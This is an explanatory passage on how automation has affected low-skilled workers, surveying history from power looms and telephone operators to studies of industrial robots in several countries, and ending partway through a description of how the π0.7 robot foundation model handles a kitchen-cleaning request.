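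Suppose a yard of cloth takes 8 hours of work and a family buys one yard a year. Better machines halve the labour and the price, and the family buys 3 yards. Another halving brings it to 7 yards, a third to 10 and a fourth to 12. The work needed to supply the family rises from 8 hours to 12 and then 14, then falls to 10 and 6. It rises at first because the family more than doubles its purchases after each of the first two halvings, and falls later because purchases less than double after each of the last two.

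Employment in American steel and car production also rose and then fell. Productivity in textiles and steel grew about as fast when those industries were adding workers as when they were losing them. Bessen therefore argues that jobs do not depend mainly on how much a technology raises productivity.

Mill workers also became better at their work. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008) separated the effect of giving each weaver more equipment from the effect of better methods, and found that labour-saving technical change accounted for almost all the growth in productivity. Much of the saving came from knowledge and skill that the weavers acquired rather than from the inventions themselves. American weaving therefore fits the argument about the past fairly well. People with little schooling worked alongside machines, learned to get more out of them, and were in demand for decades.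 That demand depended on customers continuing to buy cloth and on looms still needing weavers.

### Farmhands and horses

Threshing, the job of beating grain out of the stalks, once gave farm labourers work through the winter. Threshing machines took over that work, and in 1830 labourers across southern England smashed hundreds of them. Reapers and harvesters later did most of the cutting, and in the twentieth century tractors and combine harvesters took over much of the remaining work. People still drove the machines, looked after animals and picked delicate fruit.

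Farms produced more food with fewer people. Cheaper cloth had attracted new buyers, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so Bessen's reasoning implies that farm jobs should disappear. Consistent with this, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) report that the share of American workers employed in agriculture fell by 20 per cent per decade from 1880 to 1970. At that rate, the share in 1970 was about an eighth of what it had been in 1880.

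Deming and colleagues add that mechanisation also created factory jobs, because it made manufacturing workers more productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention that clerical employment also grew while farms were mechanising. A fall of 20 per cent a decade in farming's share of employment is only a little over 2 per cent a year, slow enough that much of the adjustment could happen through farmers' children choosing other work, though this was less help to older labourers who had lost their winter wages.

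Horses did much worse than workers. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the early twentieth century and about 3 million by 1960. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief expected the human role in production to diminish in the same way that tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the horse's role in farming.

The comparison with horses is more worrying than it first looks, because machines raised the demand for horses for a long time. The reapers, harvesters and improved ploughs of the nineteenth century needed horses to pull them. Someone who studied the evidence in 1900 could reasonably have concluded that farm machinery complements horses. Then came the tractor, which could pull all of this equipment, and once a horse's work was worth less than its feed, farmers had no reason to keep it.

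One reply is that people, unlike horses, can change jobs. A farmhand could become a machinist, a clerk or a cook, while a horse could do little except pull and carry. This is an important difference, but it only helps workers if there are other tasks that machines don't do better or more cheaply.

Another reply, from the economist Albrecht in *You are not a horse*, is that firms hire workers to get tasks done. A restaurant, for example, wants someone to take orders and correct mistakes. If AI does some of this cheaply, the restaurant may sell enough extra meals to keep its staff. This protects workers only if people still do some of the work. Farmers used horses to get fields ploughed, but cheaper ploughing did not keep horses in work, because a tractor needed no horse.

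Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote. Low-skilled workers on the whole own few machines, but a society could vote to tax the owners of robots and share out the proceeds. That would protect people's incomes, though not their jobs. Customers also sometimes prefer to deal with a person, which may help waiters and carers, but few customers care who packs their orders.

### Telephone operators

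In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call at a switchboard by plugging a wire into a socket. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network, and callers began to dial for themselves. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and technicians, who were mostly men, maintained the switches.

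*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened to the women. AT&T's regional companies switched cities to dial telephones at different times, sometimes for no obvious reason. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in 1924, while Lowell, a similar industrial town ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. The study compares 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not, and adjusts for the tendency of bigger cities to switch earlier. It covers young, white, American-born women, because AT&T hired hardly anyone else as an operator.

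After the change, the number of these women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately. Nationally, operator employment kept growing for a while because more people were getting telephones. The industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. By 1940 the number had fallen to 153,000.

**Women who were already operators.** Most women changed their surnames when they married, which makes them hard to find from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore used family trees that people had built on a genealogy website, and followed about 27,000 operators for ten years. Where they could, they compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

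Telephone operators whose city had switched to dialling were 8 percentage points less likely than those elsewhere to be operators ten years later, a reduction of about a third. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have had. This figure uses the typical pay of each occupation, so it misses any cut in a woman's pay compared with others in the same job. A government survey at the time followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs. A year later 51 were working again, 18 of them for the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

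Women who reached working age after the change were about as likely to have a job as those who reached it before. The estimated effect is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 and as typists or secretaries by 0.5. The average pay of their occupations fell by about 1 per cent, and by nearly 2 per cent for those aged 16 to 20.

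The estimate leaves some doubt. About 0.7 per cent of all young women lost the chance to be operators, and Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall in employment of that size with only a little less than 90 per cent confidence. Still, the evidence suggests that women who lost a career as an operator fared very differently from those who never started one.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the recovery happened because employers found new work for the young women who were now available. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so this growth is an example of new tasks. Cheaper telephone calls do not explain the recovery, because the switches did little to raise productivity. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had reduced demand.

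Employers looked for telephone operators with a high-school education, neat handwriting and a pleasant voice, so operators were not low-skilled by the standards of their day. Their case matters here mainly because of the jobs that replaced theirs. Waitressing grew the most. It required less education, and no machine could do it.

### What computers could not do

Computers automated a different kind of work from earlier machines. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) classified tasks by whether they were manual or mental and by whether someone could write down the steps.

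| | Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Bookkeeping, calculation: computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, management: computers complement people |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace people | Cleaning, driving a lorry: little effect either way |

A cleaner may do the same round every night, but the work is still non-routine if nobody can turn it into instructions that a machine can follow. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the model treats non-routine manual tasks as the work of unskilled labour. Under the model, computers should do little to help or harm the people in these jobs. For a large part of low-skilled work, then, computers neither made workers more productive nor replaced them.

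Programmers could not automate manual work such as clearing tables because people can't fully explain how they do it. Most adults can clear a table without breaking anything, but few could say exactly how hard to grip a wet glass or how they tell a folded napkin from a plate. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. A programmer writing rules for the task would also have to account for many variations, such as different glasses, stains and coats left on chairs.

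The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, offers an evolutionary explanation. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so almost everyone sees and moves well with little conscious effort. Mathematics is recent, so people find it hard and differ greatly in how well they do it, but that doesn't make it hard for a machine.

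Schaal used language models to score about 19,000 work tasks on Moravec's idea and three related ones. Management and science were rated most exposed to AI, and maintenance, farming and construction least. The scoring method assumes that Moravec was right, so these results are not independent evidence that manual work is safe.

Polanyi's paradox may stop applying to robots before Moravec's observation does. Polanyi's paradox limits a machine only if people have to write its rules, and a robot that learns from examples does not need written rules. Moravec's observation could still hold for such a robot if seeing and gripping take more data or better hardware than solving equations does.

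### The move into service jobs

If computers replaced people in routine work but not in cleaning or cooking, employment should have shrunk in the middle of the pay scale and grown at both ends. Economists call this pattern job polarisation, and Autor and Dorn (2013) found it in the United States. Their study defines service occupations as jobs such as preparing food, cleaning, guarding buildings, cutting hair and looking after children or the elderly. The share of all working hours in these jobs rose by 30 per cent between 1980 and 2005, after three decades of being flat or falling. Among workers who had not been to college, it rose by about half. Other jobs employing people with little education, including factory and farm work, were shrinking as a share of employment.

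A national trend could have many causes, so Autor and Dorn also compared local labour markets. Places that started out with more routine work later adopted more computers, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs. Earnings there also grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale relative to the middle. This makes it more likely that computers were responsible, though these places may have differed from others in other ways too.

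Displaced workers could move into service jobs, but many still lost out. Acemoglu and colleagues divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the country. Between 1980 and 2016, a group that lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation had its wages fall by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person by about 8 per cent. These comparisons between groups leave out any gain that automation brought to everyone. Their measure of automation includes industrial robots and other machinery as well as software.

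The same study finds that automation and new tasks together accounted for 67 to 84 per cent of the changes in relative wages between the groups. Technology that made skilled workers better at the tasks they already had accounted for no more than a few percentage points. The example of the drill therefore poorly describes how technology has changed relative wages since at least 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo also find that recent decades were worse than earlier ones, because automation displaced workers faster while new tasks appeared more slowly.

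### Narrow machines and untidy places

Earlier technology often replaced workers, as people now fear robots will. Hand spinners, handloom weavers, threshers and switchboard operators all lost their main task to a machine. The workers who gained usually did related work, like the weavers who used the cheap machine-spun yarn, or were new to the trade, like the boy who tended two looms. The claim that earlier machines mostly complemented low-skilled workers is therefore overstated.

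Each machine could do only a few tasks, and this protected low-skilled workers as a group. A power loom could not spin, sew or load a cart, and a telephone switch could not serve food. Most of the machines also needed a place prepared for them, such as a factory floor for looms or a wired exchange for switches. Industrial robots still mostly work in surroundings that engineers have arranged for them. People kept the work in kitchens, hotel rooms and building sites, where the position of things changes from day to day.

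A displaced worker could therefore usually find manual work that the new machine couldn't do, even if that work paid less or, for the handloom weavers, came too late. Horses had no such alternative, because tractors and lorries could do nearly all their work. Whether AI robots affect low-skilled workers more as the power loom affected weavers or as the tractor affected horses depends less on how many people the first robots replace than on how many other manual jobs the same robots can learn.

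## What the spread of industrial robots did to jobs and wages

Industrial robots are the closest thing to AI robots that economists have been able to study on a large scale. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, usually an arm, set up for fixed operations such as welding or packing in a workplace that engineers have prepared for it. Unlike a loom or a crane, it does its task without an operator, so it can't make the person who used to do that task any better at it.

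Most of the research uses counts from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that surveys robot suppliers. According to its 2025 report, about 4.66 million industrial robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, roughly three times as many as in 2015. Companies installed 542,000 in 2024, more than half of them in China.

Robots were much rarer in the years that most studies cover. The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s, according to *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020). The car industry used 38 per cent of all robots and the electronics industry 15 per cent. Hotels, shops and building sites had hardly any. The studies therefore show what happens when machines take over repetitive manual work in factories while people still do most other manual work.

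### Robots in American towns

Nobody counts robots town by town, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how exposed each American area was from the industries it had. They started with the rise in robots per thousand workers in each industry and subtracted the part that would have come from growth alone:

adjusted rise = (change in robots / workers) − (growth in output × initial robots / workers)

Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers and 10 robots, and its output grows by 20 per cent. It would need 2 more robots if its methods stayed the same. If it ends up with 30, it has added 20, so the adjusted rise is 18 robots per thousand workers.

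An area's exposure is the sum of these industry figures, each multiplied by the industry's share of local employment. If a tenth of a town's workers make cars and a fifth process food, and the adjusted rises in those industries are 18 and 2 robots per thousand workers, the town's exposure is 0.1 × 18 + 0.2 × 2, or 2.2 robots per thousand workers. This figure is a prediction, because a particular car plant may have bought more or fewer robots than the industry average.

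A company might automate in response to a wage demand, or stop buying robots in a local recession, so simply comparing American robot purchases with jobs and wages could be misleading. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States, to isolate the part of American adoption that came from better technology. They also used each area's mix of industries in 1970, before robots mattered. They compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007.

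One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to areas with no exposure. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo reckon that a robot does the work of only about three people, but about two-thirds of the lost jobs were outside manufacturing. When factory workers lose their pay, they spend less at local shops, builders and hairdressers, which then employ fewer people too.

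These figures compare one area with another, so they leave out effects shared by the whole country. Robots in Detroit make cars cheaper for buyers in Omaha, who can then spend more on other things, and the profits may go to shareholders anywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo added these gains using a version of the task-based model, assuming, among other things, that a robot cuts the cost of a task by 30 per cent. With the gains included, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42 per cent. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so this comes to some 400,000 jobs lost, or 3.3 per robot.

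The national figures are less certain than the local ones because they depend on the model. An earlier version of *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) put the fall in employment at 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and the fall in wages at 0.25 to 0.5 per cent. The lower estimates include only job losses in the industries that used the most robots, while the upper estimates include losses in every local industry.

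### Which workers lost

The job losses were mainly in routine manual occupations, such as machining, assembly, welding and moving materials. Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced men's employment rate by 0.57 percentage points and women's by 0.34. Men lost jobs mostly in manufacturing, while women lost them mostly in other industries, which fits the explanation that local spending fell.

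Wages fell for about the lowest-paid third of all workers. They fell for all but the best-paid 15 per cent of workers without a college degree, but only for the lowest-paid 15 per cent of college graduates. No education group gained, not even people with a master's degree or doctorate. Acemoglu and Restrepo had expected highly educated workers to benefit, and they suggest that industrial robots, unlike computers, do not directly complement such workers.

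About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs stopped looking for work, so an unemployment rate would not include them. More people claimed retirement and disability benefits. Over the longer period from 1990 to 2014, the effect on employment was about 40 per cent smaller and the effect on wages about 40 per cent larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo think some people may have found work again as local wages continued to fall.

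The main doubt about these results is that anything else that hurt car-making towns after 1990 could look like an effect of robots, because differences in car employment explain 67 per cent of the differences in exposure between areas. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the areas later exposed to robots had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990. They also estimated the effects of robots in the car industry and in other industries separately, and got similar results of −0.46 and −0.37 points. These checks make a false result less likely, but they can't rule out a separate shock to car towns that began in the 1990s.

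Areas whose industries invested heavily in computers, or in capital of all kinds, did not lose jobs or pay as a result. If anything, they did slightly better. This supports the idea that machines that take over manual tasks, such as robots, affect workers differently from equipment in general. This difference appeared before AI robots did, since ordinary factory arms were already replacing manual workers in the 1990s.

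### Seventeen countries and a dispute about the data

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries instead of places, in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but they reduced the share of work done by low-skilled people.

In early results published in the World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), Graetz and Michaels found that low-skilled workers lost part of their share of total hours and wages, middle-skilled workers lost less, and highly skilled workers saw no significant change in employment. Computers had mainly reduced demand for middle-skilled workers, so industrial robots may have affected workers further down the skill range than computers did.

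To separate the effect of robots from other influences, Graetz and Michaels needed reasons unrelated to hiring for some industries to adopt them. One was how replaceable an industry's workers were, which they judged by comparing the uses of robots with occupation titles (Graetz, 2015, *Robots at Work*). Another was how much of the work involved reaching and handling.

In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reran the analysis and found that its results depended on comparing manufacturing with industries such as farming, mining and education. Manufacturing industries had added about 2 robots per million hours worked on average, and the others fewer than 0.1. When they looked at manufacturing alone, the main results shrank towards zero. In the simplest estimate, the effect on low-skilled workers' share of hours fell by more than 90%.

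Part of the problem is that Graetz and Michaels ranked industries by how much their use of robots had grown and used the rank instead of the amount of growth. Going from the 5th percentile to the median therefore counts as much as going from the median to the 95th, even though the first adds 0.09 robots per million hours and the second adds 7.8, almost 90 times as many.

After adjusting for the age and sex of the workforce, Bekhtiar and colleagues again found that robots raised productivity within manufacturing, but the effect on wages became negative. They found no effects for 2008 to 2015, although they could not test for effects on skill groups in those years. The 17-country study is therefore good evidence that industries with many robots became more productive than industries with almost none, but weaker evidence that robots reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment.

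### Germany, Japan and China

Germany has used far more robots than the United States, and its social security records track individual workers from job to job. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the method used in the American research to 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014. The average area gained about 4.6 robots per thousand workers, but they found almost no effect on total employment. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 0.07 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.3 to +0.4 per cent.

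Dauth and colleagues estimate that each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about 2 elsewhere. These estimates are less precise than the one for the total. In their preferred version, neither is statistically distinguishable from zero under the more cautious of their two methods for measuring uncertainty.

Almost all the new jobs were in business services, which include information technology, cleaning and security. Employment in hotels, restaurants and hairdressing barely rose. Some of the gain in business services may come from outsourcing. If a factory hires a contractor to do its cleaning, a cleaning job moves from manufacturing to services, but total employment doesn't change.

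In Germany, factory workers who already had jobs became more likely to stay with their employer, often by moving to a different task in the same plant. Their new occupations generally paid more. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings that they did not easily recover. Manufacturing lost jobs largely because companies hired fewer young people, who started in services instead or went to university. Managers and scientists gained, while machine operators lost. But Dauth and colleagues found little difference between workers with and without higher education, so the German evidence does not show that robots particularly harmed the less educated.

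In Japan, robots seem to have increased employment. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, used records of robot prices from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots, the main type used by vehicle makers, became much cheaper, while assembly robots, the main type used by electronics makers, fell less in price. Because prices fell more for some industries than for others, Adachi and colleagues could estimate robots' effect on employment without assuming that companies buy them at random.

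In Japan, a 1 per cent fall in the price of robots led an industry to use 1.54 per cent more of them and to employ 0.44 per cent more people. Adachi and colleagues attribute the rise in employment to lower costs, which let manufacturers sell more. The results held when they left out the car and electrical machinery industries, where large buyers could have influenced robot prices. Across local areas, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent, and nearly all of the increase was in manufacturing.

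Chinese workers did much worse, according to *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), which followed households over time. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure to robots (a typical difference between areas) lowered employment by 7.5 per cent and hourly earnings by 9 per cent. People who kept their jobs worked 14 per cent longer. The losses fell mainly on less-educated workers. Many exposed workers took technical training, and others retired early.

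The estimates use different units, so the raw numbers are not comparable.

| Study | What it compares | Effect on employment | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 722 US areas, 1990–2007 | −0.39 points in the employment rate, relative to other areas | −1.6%, as converted by Adachi and colleagues |
| Dauth and colleagues | 402 German areas, 1994–2014 | No significant change in total | +0.07%, not significant |
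| Adachi and colleagues | Japanese industries and areas, 1978–2017 | +0.44% when robots become 1% cheaper | +2.2% |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant change in total | No direct conversion, because the study ranks industries |
| Giuntella, Lu and Wang | Chinese workers | −7.5% for one standard deviation of exposure | Depends on the size of a standard deviation |

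The Chinese figure may not be the worst, because it is for a standard deviation of exposure, which may be much more or less than one robot per thousand workers. The American, German and Japanese figures in the last column can be compared, and they differ. The German margin of error excludes a loss as large as the American one.

### Why the countries differ

Robots' effects on jobs in the United States and Germany differed mostly outside factories. Robots reduced factory employment in both countries, but other local employers then cut jobs in the United States and added them in Germany. If a third of the American losses were in manufacturing, each robot there removed about two factory jobs, close to the German figure of 1.7. Dauth and colleagues see a larger gap, putting German displacement at about half the American level.

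German car makers export worldwide. When robots lower their costs, these companies can take customers from foreign rivals, whose job losses do not appear in German statistics. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in the car industry accounted for the growth in service jobs, while robots in other industries displaced factory workers without a similar gain. Japanese manufacturers may have benefited from exports in the same way. Not every country can take customers from the others at once, so the German and Japanese results may be more favourable than the effect of robots worldwide.

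Japan started using robots early and makes them itself, which RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describes as peculiar to Japan's experience. A country that builds robots gains jobs from their spread even if the factories that use them cut staff. In the United States, areas exposed to robots lost wage income but gained no measurable income from profits or other sources, probably because the people who earned money from robots lived elsewhere.

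The German losses were concentrated in areas with weak unions. Where dismissing workers is expensive, companies have a reason to retrain a welder for another task, which protects the welder but may leave fewer openings for school-leavers. Differences in dismissal costs can also explain why the same type of robot led to dismissals in one country and less hiring in another.

**Ageing.** Robots mostly do the work of middle-aged production workers. Countries such as Germany and Japan have had fewer of these workers as their populations aged, and Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this shortage explains much of their early use of robots. A robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody, and it may keep open a factory that would otherwise have closed for lack of staff. Ageing also makes the effect of robots harder to measure, because it changes wages and employment on its own.

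The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) could not assign about 30 per cent of robots to an industry, and it has figures for individual American industries only from 2004. Its Japanese figures underwent a major reclassification, so most international studies leave Japan out. Adachi and colleagues instead used records from the Japan Robot Association, which cover robots that Japanese makers shipped within the country. Estimating the number of robots in use from these shipments requires an assumption about how long a robot lasts, which Kawaguchi gives as 12 years.

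Studies of the same subject can also get different results if they use different methods. In a separate paper, Adachi found that when the cost of using Japanese robots fell by 10 per cent, annual wage growth in the American occupations most exposed to them was 1.2 per cent lower. This is consistent with the Japanese job gains, because cheap robots can help an industry grow while lowering the wages of people who do the same tasks as the robots, relative to wages in other occupations.

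### Why companies with robots hire more people

Many studies of individual companies, including research on Spanish manufacturers cited by Dauth and colleagues, find that companies with robots add jobs. There are two problems with concluding from this that robots create employment.

A company with many orders is more likely to hire people and also more likely to buy a robot. Its workforce would have grown even without the robot, so comparing it with a company that has few orders makes robots look better for workers than they are.

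The other problem remains even if robots did cause the company to grow. Suppose an industry has five companies with 100 workers each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and expands to 110 workers. The other four lose customers and shrink to 96 each. A study of companies would find that robots raised employment by 10 per cent, or by almost 15 per cent relative to the rivals, even though employment in the industry fell from 500 to 494.

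*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) identified 598 French manufacturers, out of 55,390, that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. They made up about 1 per cent of the companies but employed about a fifth of all manufacturing workers. They became more productive and added staff, though the share of production workers in their workforce fell. But when adoption among a company's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, the company's own employment fell by about 2.5 per cent. Across an industry as a whole, a 20-point rise in adoption was associated with a fall in employment of about 3.2 per cent.

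This result is not settled even for France. Aghion, Antonin, Bunel and Jaravel (2020), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, found that automation increased employment in plants, companies and whole industries, including employment of unskilled factory workers. They studied a wide range of industrial equipment, not just robots. Industry-wide employment rose only where French companies faced international competition. The rivals that lose customers in those industries are often abroad, which again suggests that one country's job gains may overstate the effect on jobs worldwide.

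An industry is still not the whole economy, so a fall in its employment does not prove that robots reduced total employment.

### Relative losses and real wages

Acemoglu and colleagues avoided the problem of rival companies by comparing 500 groups of American workers, wherever they worked. Groups that lost a tenth of their tasks to automation had a 12 per cent fall in relative wages and an 8 per cent fall in hours. Groups that gained 10 per cent more tasks through the creation of new ones had an 8.5 per cent rise in relative wages and worked 26 per cent more hours per person. Automation and new tasks together accounted for 53 to 68 per cent of the differences in employment growth between groups.

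Judging by these figures, which cover all automation and not only robots, new tasks could restore a group's hours more easily than its pay. A group that lost a tenth of its tasks and gained a tenth in new ones would still have somewhat lower relative wages.

A group whose wages fall by 12 per cent relative to other groups may be richer or poorer than before. Suppose automation made the economy more productive, which added 15 per cent to everyone's wages, but a group that lost a tenth of its tasks also lost 12 points. That group would gain 3 per cent, while a group that lost no tasks would gain the full 15. If the common gain was only 5 per cent, the group that lost tasks would be 7 per cent worse off. A comparison between groups can measure only the 12-point gap, which is the same in both cases. In the statistical equation, the common gain is included in the constant, along with everything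 else that affected all workers.

Comparisons between groups also miss ripple effects. If displaced assemblers push down cleaners' pay, the assemblers' own loss looks smaller than it was.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also use a structural method, filling in the missing parts with the task-based model. They start with the tasks each group lost and gained, add outside estimates of how easily industries and tasks replace one another, and estimate from the data how strongly groups compete for the same work. They then use the model to calculate the rise in output, the effect of displaced workers on other groups, and the resulting change in each group's real wages. The American robot study similarly converts a local employment loss of 0.39 points into a national loss of 0.2.

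This estimate matters most to workers, but it is less certain than the comparisons behind it because it also depends on the assumed cost savings and on the model being roughly right about where displaced workers go. The finding that robots hurt welders compared with nurses is therefore more secure than the estimate of how much poorer the welders became.

### Robots in nursing homes

There is much less evidence from outside factories, and the best-known case points towards more employment. Japanese nursing homes use robots to help lift residents, monitor them at night and help them move about. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service sector* (2021) reports a study that used differences in regional subsidies to estimate the robots' effect in 2017. Homes with robots employed more care workers and more nurses.

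All of the increase was among non-regular staff, who in Japan include part-time and temporary workers. Robots doubled the number of non-regular care workers. The estimate for regular staff was negative but not statistically significant. The jobs that robots created may therefore have been less secure than the homes' existing jobs.

The economists who did this research, Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston, published further results in 2025 in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. Homes that adopted robots kept their staff longer, and care workers spent more of their time on tasks that need a human touch. Their residents had fewer pressure sores, and staff restrained them less often.

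The robots in these homes seem to have complemented the carers. Japan also had a severe shortage of carers, so a home that made the work less exhausting could fill vacant posts. But this evidence covers individual employers, so it has the same weakness as the studies of companies. A home that attracts more carers may take them from nearby homes, so total employment in care may rise by less than the study suggests, or not at all.

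The effect on jobs also depends on how many tasks the machine can do. A sensor that monitors sleeping residents can't wash or dress them. If a later robot could also lift, wash and dress residents, the nursing homes' experience with the earlier machines would be a poor guide to how many carers they would need.

### From factory arms to general-purpose robots

American, German and French studies all link industrial robots to less work for people who did the same tasks, though they differ on whether enough other jobs appeared to make up for it. The evidence on displacement applies fairly well to general-purpose robots, because a robot that packs boxes would be no more helpful to the person who used to pack them if its control system were learned rather than programmed.

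The evidence on recovery applies less well to robots with AI, because recovery depended on there being jobs that factory robots couldn't do. A young German who did not get a job on an assembly line could work for a cleaning or security company. An American welder could at least compete for work in a warehouse or on a building site. A general-purpose robot that could clean, carry and stack would compete with them for that work too. The German result may therefore be the least reliable guide to such a robot's effects, even though it looks more reassuring than the others.

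Some of the differences could favour workers. Robots that lower costs in cleaning, building and care as well as manufacturing could save customers much more than cheaper cars alone. The American losses were also partly due to a few towns depending on car plants, so that local shops suffered too when the plants cut jobs. Robots that spread across the whole country might do less damage to any one town, although displaced workers would find it harder to find work by moving.

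About two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to specialists who install, program and maintain it, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. Robots therefore raise demand for these specialists, but a robot with AI that learned new tasks without reprogramming would need fewer of them. It would also be worth buying for smaller businesses that can't afford to rebuild a workplace around a machine.

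These estimates can't be extended far beyond the range in which economists measured them. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to do so for 2015 to 2025. They calculated that if the world's robot stock quadrupled, the American employment rate would be 1 percentage point lower and wage growth 2 points lower. If it grew a little less than threefold, the losses would be about 0.6 points and 1 per cent. Actual growth was close to the second case, but much of it was in China, so the American effect was probably smaller.

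The calculation assumes that each additional robot does as much harm as the first, but Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that this may not hold once robots are common.

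## What AI adds to a robot

The industrial robots in these studies stayed mostly in factories because each one needed a workplace built around it. The first in regular use, the Unimate, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. It pulled hot die-cast parts from a press, as Alexander (2026) recounts in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined*. The press released every part in the same place, so the arm only had to repeat one movement. If AI removed the need for a specially built workplace, robots could work in the kitchens, warehouses and building sites where displaced workers have so far found other manual jobs.

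### Setting up a conventional robot

A factory that wants a robot to load metal brackets into a drilling machine usually hires a specialist called an integrator, which starts by rearranging the workplace. A person can pick a bracket out of a jumbled bin, but a conventional robot needs each one to arrive at a known spot and angle. The integrator adds a feeder that shakes the brackets into line and a fixture that clamps each one in position. It also makes a gripper to fit the bracket and bolts the robot's arm to the floor, because its program defines every position relative to the arm's base.

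A programmer then guides the arm to each point on its path, saves the coordinates and writes rules for the steps in between, such as waiting until the drill is free. The rules also have to cover whatever might go wrong. If a bracket arrives upside down and no rule deals with that, the robot stops or loads it upside down.

The arm can also injure or kill anyone who gets in its way. The integrator works out how that could happen, adds fences with gates that cut the power when someone opens them, and documents that the installation meets safety standards. This assessment covers the arm and its gripper, parts and surroundings, so a big change to any of them may require a new assessment.

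Little of this work carries over to a bracket of a different shape. Cameras can help a robot find parts on a moving belt, but engineers still have to set up the cameras for those parts. If the set-up costs $120,000 and the robot saves 40 cents a bracket, the factory must make 300,000 brackets to recover that cost, not counting the price of the arm. A supplier to a car maker might do that in a few months, but a workshop that makes 2,000 each of fifty different brackets would never recover the cost.

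*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) cites earlier research that found deployment cost and integration time to be major barriers compared with the cost of hardware. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to specialists, so even if the robot arm were free, the total cost would fall by only about a third.

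### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers can adapt to many tasks and kinds of robot. Most are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The network learns from examples which movements suit what the cameras show, so nobody has to write rules for tasks such as holding a wet glass.

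One of the most fully documented AI models for robots is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence published in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) built it on a smaller Google model that could already relate images to text, then trained it on recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control through household and other tasks. They added data from other laboratories' robots, first-person videos of people at work, material from the web, and recordings of earlier models attempting tasks, including many failures.

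Training on failures can make a robot worse, since the network may learn a blend of good and bad technique. Ai and colleagues avoided this by labelling recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15 per cent of the recordings reached. To test the labels, they trained versions of the model on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. The model kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but the extra data could make it worse if they left the labels out. This matters for cost because clumsy recordings are much easier to collect than expert ones.

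If someone asks a robot running π0.7 to clean a kitchen, the process goes roughly like this:

1. One network breaks the request into steps and produces the next one, such as "open the fridge door".
2. Another network can generate a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, for example with the gripper around the handle. It makes a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds.
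3. The main model combines the step and the picture with images from up to four cameras, some from the past few seconds, and the positions of the robot's joints.
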